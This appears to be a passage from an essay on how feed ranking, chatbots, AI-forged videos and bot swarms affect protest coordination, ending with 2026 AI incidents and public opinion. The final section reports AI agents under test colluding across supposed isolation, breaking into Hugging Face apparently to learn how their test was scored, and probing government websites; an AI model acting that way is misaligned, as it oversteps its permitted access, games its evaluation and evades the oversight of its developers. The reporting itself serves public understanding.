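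The newest of these experiments, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), tested X's own ranking. The researchers paid 4,965 US users to spend about seven weeks of 2023 on either the ranked or the chronological feed, chosen at random. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one moved some opinions to the right. For example, the share who considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable rose from about 20 to 25 percent. Among people who had previously used the ranked feed, switching to the chronological one had no comparable effect. One likely reason is that the ranking had led them to follow conservative activists, whose posts they still saw in the chronological feed. But the two groups had originally chosen different feeds, so they may also have differed in other ways.

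The ranked feed showed posts from news organisations 58 percent less often than the chronological feed did, and posts from political activists 27 percent more often. This could help a protest, because activists announce marches, or hinder it, because people may want a news report to confirm that a march is really happening.

These experiments tracked attitudes and platform use, and their main results do not include protest attendance. They also altered the feeds of scattered individuals whose friends mostly kept their usual ones. Because a person deciding whether to join a cascade cares about what everyone else has seen, changing every feed in a city at once could have an effect that no experiment of this kind would detect.

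Facebook measured turnout in an experiment on 61 million people during the 2010 US congressional elections. Some saw a plain message telling them to vote, while others also saw pictures of friends who said they had voted. Tufekci reports that the version with friends brought about 340,000 additional people to the polls. That is only about half a percent of the people in the experiment, but it came from a single message. The experiment measured voting rather than protesting.

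### VK and the Russian protests of 2011

The best evidence on street protest comes from Russia, where people demonstrated in many cities in December 2011 after fraud in a parliamentary election. *Social Media and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2020) examines whether VK, the country's most popular social network, increased protest turnout. Cities with many VK users might have protested more anyway, so the study uses chance differences in where the network first spread. Pavel Durov launched VK in 2006 and invited other students at Saint Petersburg State University to join, and they brought in friends and relatives at home. This gave VK an early start in cities that happened to have sent more students to the university in Durov's years. The study compares those cities with others, adjusting for how many students each had sent a few years earlier or later.

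"Social Media and Protest Participation: Evidence from Russia" estimates that 10 percent more VK users in a city raised the chance of a protest by 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19 percent. VK use in 2011 did not predict where people had protested before VK existed, which makes it less likely that cities with more VK users had always been more prone to protest.

Enikolopov and colleagues think VK made it easier for people to coordinate protests. Its effect was larger in bigger cities and appeared only once the number of users passed a certain level. Larger cities whose users were split between VK and Facebook had fewer protests, although people discussed the fraud on both networks. VK doesn't seem to have increased protest by turning people against the government. Support for the ruling party was higher where more people used VK, and a few weeks before the election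 people in those cities were less likely to say they were ready to protest. The study can't separate the effect of learning where to meet from that of learning that friends were going. It also compares cities with more and fewer users, so it doesn't test the effect of ranking posts differently. Still, if splitting people between two networks makes it harder for them to organise, feeds that show each person different posts may do the same within one network.

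The size of the effect is uncertain. In an *Online Corrigendum*, Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2023) reported that they had used wrong coordinates for 58 of their 625 cities. After the correction, the number of students from Durov's years no longer reliably predicted the number of VK users, and the method depends on that link. A standard measure of the link's strength, for which researchers usually want a value of about 10, fell from 11 to 0.7. They attribute the drop to adjusting for each city's distance from both Moscow and Saint Petersburg, because the corrected distances are so closely correlated that the analysis can hardly separate their effects. Using only one of the distances, or using driving distances, restores the original findings.

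This repair makes sense, but the economists chose it after the original analysis had failed. Without the repair, cities that had sent more students in Durov's years were still more likely to have protests, though the evidence that they had larger crowds is weaker. In a simple comparison of cities, which ignores where the students came from, having 10 percent more VK users is also associated with a higher chance of a protest, but only by about 0.6 percentage points.

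### When people see only part of the crowd

A ranking that hid some of the posts about a protest could make turnout look lower without hiding the protest altogether. Suppose ten people have thresholds of 0, 0, 0, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30, 40 and 100 percent. The three with a threshold of 0 start protesting. If everyone can see the true turnout of 30 percent, the next five join at once, bringing turnout to 80 percent. The person with a threshold of 40 follows, and turnout stops at 90 percent.

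Now suppose that people see only a fixed fraction of the true turnout, k. In Granovetter's notation, the share protesting at the next step is

r(t + 1) = C(k × r(t))

The table gives the true percentage at each step, with the percentage people see in brackets.

| Step | k = 0.5 | k = 0.4 | k = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 (15) | 30 (12) | 30 (9) |
| 1 | 50 (25) | 40 (16) | 30 (9) |
| 2 | 70 (35) | 50 (20) | |
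| 3 | 80 (40) | 60 (24) | |
| 4 | 90 (45) | 60 (24) | |

When people see only half the crowd, they first see 15 percent turnout, which is enough for those with thresholds of 10 and 15 percent to join. True turnout rises to 50 percent, people see 25 percent, and the next two join. The protest still reaches 90 percent turnout, but it takes four steps instead of two, which gives the police more time to react. When people see 40 percent of the crowd, turnout stops at 60 percent because the next person needs to see 25 percent and sees only 24. When people see 30 percent of the crowd, nobody joins the first three protesters.

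So hiding half the crowd only slows this protest, while hiding a little more can keep most of its members from joining. In 2023, X's ranked feed showed news organisations' posts at roughly 0.42 times the rate of the chronological feed. If k were 0.42, the protest would stop growing at 70 percent. People don't estimate a crowd by counting posts, though, so the comparison only gives an idea of scale. With other thresholds, the protest could collapse sooner or not at all. And if people behaved like the Hong Kong students, more of them would protest when shown a smaller crowd.

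### A private answer from a chatbot

Far more people get news from feeds than from chatbots. Half of US adults got news from social media at least sometimes, according to a 2024 Pew Research Center fact sheet cited by Gauthier and colleagues. In a 2025 Pew survey, about 9 percent got news from chatbots at least sometimes. The Reuters Institute's 2025 Digital News Report, which covered 48 markets, found that 7 percent of people used chatbots for news each week, as did 15 percent of those under 25. Both figures have probably risen since.

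A chatbot that answers honestly can still leave people unable to coordinate. Suppose that on Friday a thousand people in a town each ask a chatbot whether anything is planned for Saturday, and it correctly tells them about a march from the station at noon. Each person now knows about the march but not who else does, like the colleagues whose e-mail hid the other addresses. A woman who would march only with several hundred others still can't tell whether that many will come. A post about the march would at least show her how many people had liked it. If the chatbot adds that hundreds of others have asked, she has to trust that figure and guess whether the others were given it too. The company could partly solve this problem by publishing one answer about the march where everyone could read it.

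Comparing chatbot answers would help less than comparing newspapers. The wording of answers varies partly at random, and some chatbots also use a person's location or earlier conversations. If one neighbour's answer mentions the march and the other's doesn't, they can't tell whether the omission was deliberate. To find out, they would have to ask the same question many times from several accounts.

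Chatbots also make many unintended mistakes. A 2025 study coordinated by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of chatbots' answers to questions about the news. In October 2025, X's chatbot, Grok, wrongly dated a video of a large "No Kings" protest in Boston to 2017. Its replies were public, so journalists saw the mistake and corrected it. If the replies had been private, users who believed them would have had no reason to look for a correction.

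### How people could detect hidden ranking

During the 2013 Gezi Park protests in Turkey, anyone could see that the main television channels were not covering the protests, and people marched to the stations to demand coverage. But organisers whose posts get few views on a ranked feed can't tell whether the feed ranked the posts low or people aren't interested.

One person can learn little from her own feed about whether ranking hides protest posts. Suppose that 5 percent of the posts in a chronological feed concern a protest, and ranking cuts this to 2 percent. In 100 posts she would expect to see two instead of five, but even in the chronological feed she would have about a 12 percent chance of seeing two or fewer. If 500 people each save 100 posts from each feed, they should find about 2,500 protest posts in the chronological feeds and 1,000 in the ranked ones, a difference too large to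 be due to chance. Gauthier and colleagues collected their evidence this way, using a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts from each feed for several hundred volunteers.

Such a comparison can show that a platform demotes a topic, but not why. At the time of Ferguson, Facebook's usual practice of ranking posts higher when people liked them would have been enough to demote posts about the protests. Researchers could test for a deliberate rule against protest content by publishing pairs of posts that differ only in whether they mention a protest, much as King and colleagues did to study Chinese censorship. If readers react to both posts equally often but the platform shows the protest post to far fewer people, popularity is a poor explanation for the difference.

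Publishing the code is a limited check, because a company can change the weights the next day. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to disclose the main factors in their rankings and offer a feed that isn't based on profiling. It also gives approved researchers a right to request data. All of these checks rely on the platform to some extent. If it recognised the researchers' accounts, it could show them an unmanipulated feed. If it altered the chronological feed too, volunteers would have no reliable feed to compare the ranked one with.

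Some recent complaints about suppressed protest content are better supported than others. After the arrest of Istanbul's mayor in March 2025 set off large protests, X said that Turkish authorities had ordered it to block more than 700 accounts, including those of journalists and students. This is good evidence that the authorities tried to suppress news of the protests, but the order was to block accounts, which people can notice, not to change how posts were ranked.

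The evidence from the United States in January 2026 is weaker. Days after new owners took over TikTok's American business, federal agents shot and killed Alex Pretti in Minneapolis. Users complained that videos criticising immigration agents would not upload or got no views. TikTok blamed a power cut at a data centre, and California's governor announced a review. A power cut would have affected videos on every subject, but people posting about a killing were more likely to suspect censorship, and the change of owners gave them some reason to. Their complaints can't establish whether TikTok censored the videos, because they don't show what happened to other videos uploaded in the same hours.

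## Forged videos and invented crowds: how strangers could come to trust each other

People following the protests in Iran in January 2026 couldn't be sure the videos they saw were real, unlike the people who suspected TikTok of hiding their own videos that month. Little genuine footage got out because the internet was cut, and people elsewhere made their own with AI. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, found seven AI-generated videos of the protests with about 3.5 million views in total. Both supporters and opponents of the government had made them, according to The Straits Times' *AI-created Iran protest videos gain traction*.

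One fake video of the Iran protests, showing women smashing a paramilitary force's vehicle, got nearly 720,000 views from a single post on X. Others showed protesters renaming streets after President Trump. The National's *Fake AI videos of Iran protests 'fill void' left by internet shutdown* (2026) explains that Iran International, a Persian-language channel, had reported one genuine case of this, and the fakes made the practice look common across the country. The German broadcaster DW examined a video of an enormous pro-government crowd and found a visual error, a person emerging from a flag.

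These videos probably changed little inside Iran while the blackout lasted, because most Iranians couldn't watch them. They were more likely to mislead people abroad about what the protesters wanted and how many Iranians supported the government.

### A school protest in Barcelona

In Barcelona, the misleading material reached the people who turned up to protest. From about 20 October 2026, anonymous TikTok accounts using the name Blocus advertised a protest for better schools, modelled on a movement in France. Their posters carried QR codes that led to WhatsApp groups. Infobae's *Los Mossos atribuyen a grupos organizados de TikTok el “reclutamiento”* (2026) reports that the first messages in these groups called for a peaceful protest and warned against attacking shops. Later messages were about which shops to loot.

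Hundreds of young people met in Plaça de Catalunya on 24 October. Rioters damaged or looted 23 shops, and 14 regional police officers were injured. Police arrested 133 people that day, according to Europa Press' *Detenido otro menor presuntamente vinculado a 'Blocus'* (2026).

Sara García Santamaría, who teaches journalism at the University of Valencia, argues in Digi24's *Proteste false, consecințe reale* that the protest was a fabrication. She cites about 20 TikTok accounts and AI-generated posters of burning streets. Her claim may go too far, since the early messages suggest that some people wanted an ordinary protest and others took it over. The suspects described in Onda Cero's *Prisión provisional, comunicada y sin fianza para un presunto "ideólogo"* are 16 to 21 years old. If the police are right, a few young people did this with ordinary accounts and an image generator.

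The call also caused trouble for a real protest in the same square, where people demanding affordable housing had been camping for a month. They disowned the gathering, closed off their camp and sheltered families trapped by the fighting, according to Infobae's *Blocus, la plataforma anónima que alentó la protesta violenta* (2026). Someone who saw only a clip of masked teenagers in that square could easily have blamed the campers.

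A second call, for 31 October, failed. Police checked the identities of 1,440 people in Barcelona that weekend, which may be enough to explain the failure, though some people may also have stopped trusting the accounts.

### Crowds that never met

Forged videos can do harm by deceiving people, or by making them so used to forgeries that they stop believing real videos.

In September 2026, fact-checkers at Euronews described TikTok videos of invented protests in six European countries. Some had more than 300,000 views. In one, a reporter held a microphone with the logo of Portugal's public broadcaster in front of a building that would have stood in the river Tagus. TikTok had labelled the videos as AI-generated, but some viewers still believed they were real. Jauns.lv's *Protesti, kuru nemaz nebija* points out that a huge crowd is a political argument because it suggests that discontent is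 everywhere. It adds that view counts can't show how many people were convinced.

Forgers can therefore fake evidence of turnout by faking a crowd. They can also prepare viewers for the lack of news coverage. In a video of an invented British march, one man says that the mainstream media refuses to show the crowd, and another tells viewers to share the video. A viewer who looks for a news report and finds none may take this as proof that the first man was right. Full Fact's *AI-generated protest video shared thousands of times online* identified the video as AI-generated partly by an invisible watermark that Google's AI tools add.

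Some forgeries are based on real events. A fake video of a march across Westminster Bridge appears to reuse imagery from a real London protest of September 2025, according to Full Fact's *Video of large anti-immigration protest in London was made or edited*. After Iran's authorities killed thousands of protesters, people shared an image of residents cleaning blood from the streets. Full Fact concluded that the image was probably AI-generated. Exposing such an image is also risky, because readers who learn that it is fake may start to doubt the killings.

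Forgers often don't need AI. During protests in France in October 2026, a clip of people throwing fireworks got almost six million views, more than all seven Iranian fakes together, but it was filmed in Tbilisi in 2024. The French protests were real, and the interior ministry estimated that 550,000 people took part on 17 October, according to Jauns.lv's *Eiropa deg, interneta "troļļi" smejās*. Many forgers want to make money rather than influence a protest. Antena 3's *Furia fermierilor europeni, exploatată pentru bani* reports that people made fake videos of farmers' protests mostly to earn money from clicks.

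### Real graves called fake

On 28 February 2026, American strikes hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian authorities said about 170 people had died, most of them children. When Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small graves, some opposition accounts abroad called it AI-generated. Investigators later confirmed it was authentic. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) notes that Iran's government has itself long dismissed evidence of its violence as foreign fabrication.

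They also describe Saeed Ismail, a young man in Gaza who was raising money online to feed his family. Users of the social network Bluesky decided he was an AI creation because the English embroidered on his blanket made no sense. The text was a misprint on a cheap blanket, but he spent hours trying to prove he existed.

This kind of doubt can put people in danger. Alimardani and Rigot write that during the Israeli attacks of June 2025, many Iranians assumed their government was exaggerating the deaths until they saw the damage themselves. Fake AI-generated emergency alerts were circulating alongside the official ones. Nobody measured how many people disbelieved the real warnings.

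When everybody knows that fakes are common, a guilty person can dismiss true evidence as fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call this benefit the liar's dividend. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested it in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024). In five survey experiments, more than 15,000 American adults read or watched reports of real politicians' scandals, followed by invented responses from the politicians. Some responses suggested that nobody could know what was true, and others urged supporters to rally against lying opponents. Both kinds raised support for the politician more than an apology or silence did.

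This worked against written reports but hardly at all against video. However, the researchers collected their answers before tools for generating video from text became widely available, so protesters with phones may not be able to count on the same result now. Americans judging a politician also have weeks to decide, while a person deciding whether to join a march tonight may stay home just because she isn't sure the crowd in the video is real.

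### How well people spot a fake

Alexander Diel and colleagues, in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (2024), pooled the results of 56 papers. People told real from fake correctly about 55.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They did best with voices, at 62 percent, and worst with text, at 52 percent. None of these averages was reliably better than guessing.

Individual experiments give a sense of what this means:

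- Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid (2022) found that people sorted real from synthetic faces with 48 percent accuracy. Training raised this to 59 percent. Another group rated the synthetic faces slightly more trustworthy than the real ones.
- Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Farid (2025) played people a real voice and an AI clone of it. Listeners thought both came from the same person about 80 percent of the time.
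- Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025) had people chat for five minutes with a human and a language model at once. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to play a particular kind of person, judges picked it as the human 73 percent of the time.

The generators have improved since, so these figures probably overstate how well people can detect fakes today. The participants were also looking for fakes, which someone scrolling through a feed usually isn't. But people viewing a feed have clues that are missing in a laboratory, such as who posted the video and whether a friend was there.

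### AI agents that simulate agreement

A forger who can invent one convincing person can invent thousands. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that keep their identities and memories over time and work towards a shared goal while varying what they say. The agents adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can work on several platforms.

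Older networks of fake accounts could be detected because they posted the same text at the same time. AI agents in a swarm could each use the slang of a different community and like one another's posts. To a reader, people who normally disagree, such as trade unionists and churchgoers, would appear to have reached the same opinion independently. Since people judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it, she might adopt it or keep quiet about her own. Schroeder and colleagues think that such agents could speed up collective action as well as dampen it, perhaps by working at the edges of social networks, where mobilization often begins.

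The article acknowledges that much of this is projection, and it cites contrary evidence. When a Russian agency ran fake Twitter accounts during the 2016 US election, 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of the material, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues reply that human operators were slow and expensive, and that AI removes those limits. A swarm could therefore post more, but more people wouldn't necessarily see the posts or believe them.

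Fake people can have a clearer effect when they all pressure the same person. In 2022 several accounts complained to Lasse Collin, the volunteer who maintained a file-compression program called XZ Utils, that he was too slow and should share control. He gave more responsibility to a helpful newcomer named Jia Tan. In 2024 Jia Tan added a hidden way into computers that used the program. A Microsoft engineer found it by luck. Nobody has identified the people behind the accounts, but many security researchers think they were working together. A few accounts were enough because Collin was alone and didn't know how many real users agreed with the complaints.

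Trying to catch swarms creates another problem for an uprising. Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to watch constantly for accounts that act together in statistically unlikely ways. But a real movement also appears suddenly, with thousands of people posting the same meeting time and place. A detector could mistake it for a swarm, and whoever ran the detector could block the movement deliberately and claim it was a mistake.

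### How much a call to gather is worth

Suppose a woman thinks there is an even chance that real organisers have planned a gathering this week, and knows that they always post a call when they have. Forgers post a fake call in some of the weeks without a real one. If q is the chance that they do, the chance that a call she sees is real is

0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5q) = 1 ÷ (1 + q)

In 100 weeks there are 50 real calls. If forgers post a fake in one in ten of the other weeks, they add five fakes, so a call has a 50 in 55, or 91 percent, chance of being real. If they post a fake in every one of those weeks, she sees 100 calls, and each has a 50 percent chance of being real, which is what she believed before she looked.

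So by posting often enough, the forgers can make her ignore the real organisers too, even without fooling her. If she goes out only when she is at least 80 percent sure a call is real, she will stop responding once forgers fill more than a quarter of the empty weeks with fake calls.

Seeing the same call in several places makes it more credible only if different people control those places. The table shows how credible a call is when it appears on all three of her usual channels.

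| Chance of a fake call in an empty week | Three forgers, acting separately | One forger behind all three |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.9% | 91% |
| 50% | 89% | 67% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% |

A thousand accounts that confirm a call are worth no more than one if a single system runs them all.

A false report of a gathering can come true if enough people believe it. In February 2026 thousands of teenagers came to a hoax meeting of "therians", people who feel a deep connection to some animal, near Barcelona's Arc de Triomf. The Catalan newspaper Ara found hardly any therians there. A system meant to keep the streets empty could therefore draw a crowd by announcing a fake protest. It could instead split the crowd by spreading calls to ten different squares for the same evening, including the real one. If people could not tell which call was real and chose at random, only about a tenth of them would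 reach the right square, and those at the other nine would have to decide whether anyone else was coming.

### Meeting, vouching and signing

The simplest way to make q small is to hear the call from someone in person, because no machine can yet pass for a human face to face. But meeting in person doesn't show whose side someone is on. Police officers infiltrated neighbourhood chats in Belarus, and an AI system with money could pay people to attend meetings.

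One person can meet only so many others, so people vouch for friends to other friends, as readers of the *Chronicle* in effect did when they passed it on. Suppose a group starts with ten people, and every month each member brings in one person she trusts. The group would double each month and pass a million members in the seventeenth. Real groups would grow more slowly, because friends know many of the same people and soon run out of new ones to bring in.

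Mistakes add up along the chain. If one vouch in a hundred goes to an infiltrator, a chain of 17 vouches has about a 16 percent chance of including at least one. Requiring two vouches for each newcomer would stop a lone infiltrator from filling the group with invented members. But if each member still vouched once a month, the group would grow by half each month instead of doubling, and would need 29 months to reach a million.

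Digital signatures let people who have met once keep trusting each other's messages at a distance. Each person has a secret key for signing messages and a matching public key that anyone can use to check the signature. They exchange public keys in person, because a forger who carried the keys between them could substitute his own. After that, nobody can forge a person's messages without stealing that person's secret key.

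Getting people to use such tools properly is hard. In *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (1999), Alma Whitten and J. D. Tygar gave 12 people 90 minutes to sign and encrypt an e-mail with a program called PGP, and a third of them succeeded. Today's messaging apps automate most of these steps, but few users compare keys in person. CANVAS, a group that trains nonviolent activists, claims in *Closing the Gap* that activists often wait a year or more for training and tools after a technology becomes widely available, but it gives no source.

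Signatures fail altogether if an AI controls the phones. The operating system could sign a fake message with the owner's key or mark a forged one as verified. Two friends could instead meet, write the same 20 code words on paper, and use each word once to show that a message is genuine. A system that read the message could still delay it or change the rest of the text, so the word would have to stand for the plan itself, such as "the station at noon". The friends would need a separate list for every other person they wanted to reach.

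### Records for cameras and credentials for people

A content provenance record is a signed history attached to a photo or video. The C2PA standard, which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others developed, lets a camera sign a picture when taking it and lets editing software record each change. A viewer can then check where the picture came from, but she still can't tell whether it is true, because someone could have pointed the camera at a screen showing a fake. In 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates for one of its cameras after a user got the camera to sign an image it hadn't taken.

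Most real videos have no such record, and platforms often strip it out of those that do, so its absence proves nothing. Antena 3 notes that labels on AI videos also often disappear when other accounts repost the videos. Google's watermark can identify only material made with tools that add it. All these methods depend on the makers of cameras and generators being honest. A system that controlled those makers could sign its own forgeries as genuine and leave real footage unsigned. Protesters also may not want a signed history of their footage if it could lead police to the person who filmed it.

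*Personhood credentials* (2024), by Steven Adler and more than 30 co-authors, proposes a way to prove that an account belongs to a person without revealing who that person is. She would first prove to an issuer, such as a government office, that she is human, perhaps by appearing in person. The issuer would give her only one credential. Her device could then prove to a website that she held a valid credential without revealing which one, so neither the website nor the issuer could track her across sites. The proposal assumes that AI can't imitate people offline or break the best encryption.

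Besides detecting bots, such a credential could help people coordinate an uprising. People could anonymously pledge to strike on Monday if 40,000 others did, and everyone could see a total that counted nobody twice. This would remove much of the pressure to falsify preferences. Some people might sell their credentials, and secret police officers would be entitled to one each, but both problems would be limited.

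A dishonest issuer has no such limit. It could give itself a million credentials, or refuse them to people it disliked, and the total would look as trustworthy as before. Adler and co-authors favour several issuers, partly to avoid concentrating power. This protects people only while some issuers remain independent and everyone knows which ones. A compromised phone would also defeat the scheme for its owner, because it could vote in her name.

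### Signals that cost something

When the baker, the bus driver and the teacher all go on strike, everyone in the neighbourhood can see for themselves that it is real, and each striker has given up a day's wages. An AI-generated video of a closed bakery wouldn't fool a customer who walks past and sees it open. On 24 March 2021, less than two months after the army seized power in Myanmar, shops closed and people stayed at home in towns across the country. People could see from their windows that their neighbours had joined, and because they stayed at home, there was no crowd for soldiers to shoot at.

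But people can see only their own streets, so news of strikes in other towns would still have to pass along a chain like the *Chronicle*'s. The signal is also reliable only if nobody is paying or forcing people to send it. Governments have often ordered public employees to attend rallies, and a system that managed wages or deliveries could close a bakery by not sending it flour.

A first strike needs a date too, so somebody has to announce one and be believed. After that, the strikers could agree face to face to stop work every Monday and ignore any message cancelling a strike. Forgers could then no longer call off the strikes, but the strikers would still have to decide what to do about a report that soldiers were shooting people in the next town, because it might be true.

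## The AI incidents of 2026: would the public see loss of control as a grievance?

The shopkeepers who went on strike in Myanmar knew they were protesting against a coup. A loss of control over AI might be harder to recognise, and people who don't recognise a grievance have no reason to look for others who share it. The events of 2026 offer a partial test because AI agents acted against their developer's wishes, the developer said so publicly, and pollsters asked Americans about AI before and after.

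### The breach and the pauses

Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages, and that about 700 joined the attack. METR thought the agents' main aim was to learn how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

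OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August. In September it disclosed that agents had also probed US government websites, including a Medicare portal. Within hours it paused the training of its latest models, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). It then shelved a model planned for release in October. People could still stop the systems, so these incidents were warnings of a loss of control rather than an actual loss of control.

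### Polls before and after July

Most Americans disliked AI before the incidents. In a Quinnipiac University poll in March, 55 percent said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 65 percent opposed a data centre in their community (Birnbaum, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*, 2026). Four in five were at least somewhat worried about AI (Newsmax, *Quinnipiac Poll*, 2026).

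Public opinion seems to have changed little afterwards. Reuters and Ipsos have asked since March whether AI has a negative effect on society. In August, 36 percent thought so, and in a poll that ended on 20 September, 39 percent did, the highest share yet, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. If the August sample was about as large as September's 1,277 people, chance alone could produce a gap of nearly 4 points. Both polls came after the breach, so even a real rise could be as much a response to the warnings of early September, when a researcher at Anthropic, another AI company, resigned in public over the risk of human extinction, as to the breach itself.

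Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* describes an August survey of 1,000 adults in which opposition to local data centres was again 65 percent. The two polls were run by different pollsters and asked slightly different questions, so there may have been a small change, but the breach clearly didn't change opinion much.

Many of these opinions also seem weakly held. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, only 11 percent called AI's effect on society positive, and about half were unsure or gave no answer. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll a few weeks later, almost everyone chose a side, and 57 percent said AI was bad for society, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The two questions differed, but many people seem to have no firm view of AI and lean against it when asked.

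### Who marched

In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55 percent of respondents said slowing AI development would be a good thing. That share of American adults is roughly 150 million people, but the marches on AI companies drew a few hundred at most.

Stop the AI Race, a group led by the former AI researcher Michaël Trazzi, drew nearly 200 protesters in San Francisco in March, by his own count. It held its largest march there on 11 July, the day the attack on Hugging Face began and five days before the public heard about the attack. Financial Express' *Stop AI Race* (2026) puts the crowd at about 400, while Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* puts it at just over 200.

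The next march, on 17 September, came amid the news about AI companies asking for a slowdown. *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (Africanews, 2026) reports dozens of marchers, and *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) reports about two dozen. It took place on a Thursday morning, when most people are at work, so the march on Saturday 14 November is a better comparison with July. *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado* (La Nación) reports about 150 people in San Francisco and about 100 in Paris that day, and says the group held rallies in some 20 cities. The movement had spread to more places without drawing bigger crowds in San Francisco. London was similar, with more than 300 marchers in February and "hundreds" in November, according to *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* (Yeni Şafak).

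Preference falsification is a poor explanation for these numbers. Americans could tell a pollster or a neighbour that they distrusted AI without risk, and newspapers published the poll results, so anyone could learn that most people wanted a slowdown. More likely, few wanted it badly enough to spend a Saturday marching, or they doubted a march would achieve it. Opp and Gern's survey in Leipzig points to the second reason, since people there marched when they thought they personally had influence. Some may also have left the marching to others, as the students in Hong Kong did.

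AI company employees also protested, in an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. By Lohmann's reasoning, the public should learn more from their signatures than from the same number of marchers, because employees know the systems and have well-paid jobs to lose. Employees could also stop working on the systems, which marchers can't do. The September marchers asked them to resign, which is a much bigger step than signing a letter.

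### What people did turn out for

Nearly 200 students walked out of an arts school in New Haven, Connecticut, in November because the school had used AI to make a poster celebrating one of them. The student, Gabriel, did not want his image in an AI system, and he and a friend planned first a petition and then the walkout, according to WSHU's *New Haven students walk out over AI* (2026). The walkout drew about as many people as Trazzi's first march on three of the world's leading AI companies.

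Parents and students held rallies against Google's AI in schools in seven cities that month. A lawsuit had just alleged that Google's chatbot, on a school laptop, helped a 13-year-old girl plan her suicide. Mother Jones' *Stop stealing our imaginations* (2026) reports that Google had announced a week earlier that it would switch off its AI tools for schools unless administrators turned them on.

Data centres produced the clearest result. In the elections of 3 November, voters backed the side opposing development in 40 of 41 local ballot contests. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) also found big majorities against having a data centre nearby. Yet in polling by the Republican firm Cygnal, AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1 percent (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). These results are compatible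 because a ballot measure lets people act on a minor grievance in a few seconds while they are voting on other things.

*Ideology, Frame Resonance, and Participant Mobilization*, by the sociologists David Snow and Robert Benford (1988), offers a way to understand the difference. It argues that organisers have to interpret hardship for people by saying what is wrong and who is to blame, proposing a remedy, and giving people a reason to act themselves. The account also has to match people's experience. The table applies this to the protests of 2026.

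| | Who is to blame | Harm people feel | Remedy | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School poster | The school | A friend's picture, the value of their own art | Ask students to make posters | Nearly 200 students at one school |
| AI in classrooms | Google and school districts | Children's learning and safety | Switch it off | Rallies in seven cities |
| Data centre | The developer | Water, noise, bills | Vote no | 40 wins in 41 contests |
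| Breach of Hugging Face | OpenAI, its agents, or the race between companies | None, for most people | A pause or an international treaty | Marches of a few dozen to a few hundred |

Harm is the weakest part of the case that the public would see the breach as a grievance. Most people had never heard of Hugging Face, and their lives were the same the day after. The remedy was also remote, since someone in San Francisco can't vote for a treaty between the United States and China.

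Framing theory has much the same weakness as the threshold models, because after a protest it is easy to say that the message must have suited its audience. If the July march had drawn 40,000 people, the same table could have listed "survival" as the harm. But the theory does predict that a future incident that empties bank accounts or closes hospitals would bring out far more people than one in which an AI breaks into a software company, even if experts consider the break-in more alarming.

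### Control by whom?

Large majorities say they care about control. In an AP-NORC poll in late September, 64 percent of adults, including majorities of both Democrats and Republicans, said AI was developing too quickly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). About as many said the same of protecting workers, so the answers don't show which of the two concerns people would act on.

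The ABC poll separated the fears. Respondents said whether each of several outcomes was a "high risk":

- AI hacking into secure computer systems, 73 percent;
- the loss of many jobs, 65 percent;
- people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, 62 percent;
- greater economic inequality, 54 percent;
- human extinction, 33 percent.

A third of the country sees a high risk of extinction. If even one in a thousand of those people had marched, the crowd would have been close to 90,000. But people may rate a risk as high without thinking about it much. In the August survey on data centres, only 13 percent of respondents mentioned a broad distrust of AI or its makers, while 28 percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent noise and other effects on their quality of life, and 10 percent utility bills.

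"Control" can also mean control over companies. On 20 October activists held walkouts in about 50 places under the slogan "Freeze AI". The organisers' page, Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, calls for the people to decide the future of AI instead of "big tech CEOs". KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reports that about two dozen people protested outside OpenAI's office, where one sign read "We Didn't Elect Big Tech". Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins* describes speakers at a Colorado engineering college whose complaints included cheating, the climate and a shortage of programming jobs. Students in WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout* worried about surveillance and about software that rejects job applicants. Andrew Mamo, a Democratic campaign adviser quoted by Mills, came closest to describing a grievance about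 control when he said voters felt that "the world was spinning faster and less and less in their control".

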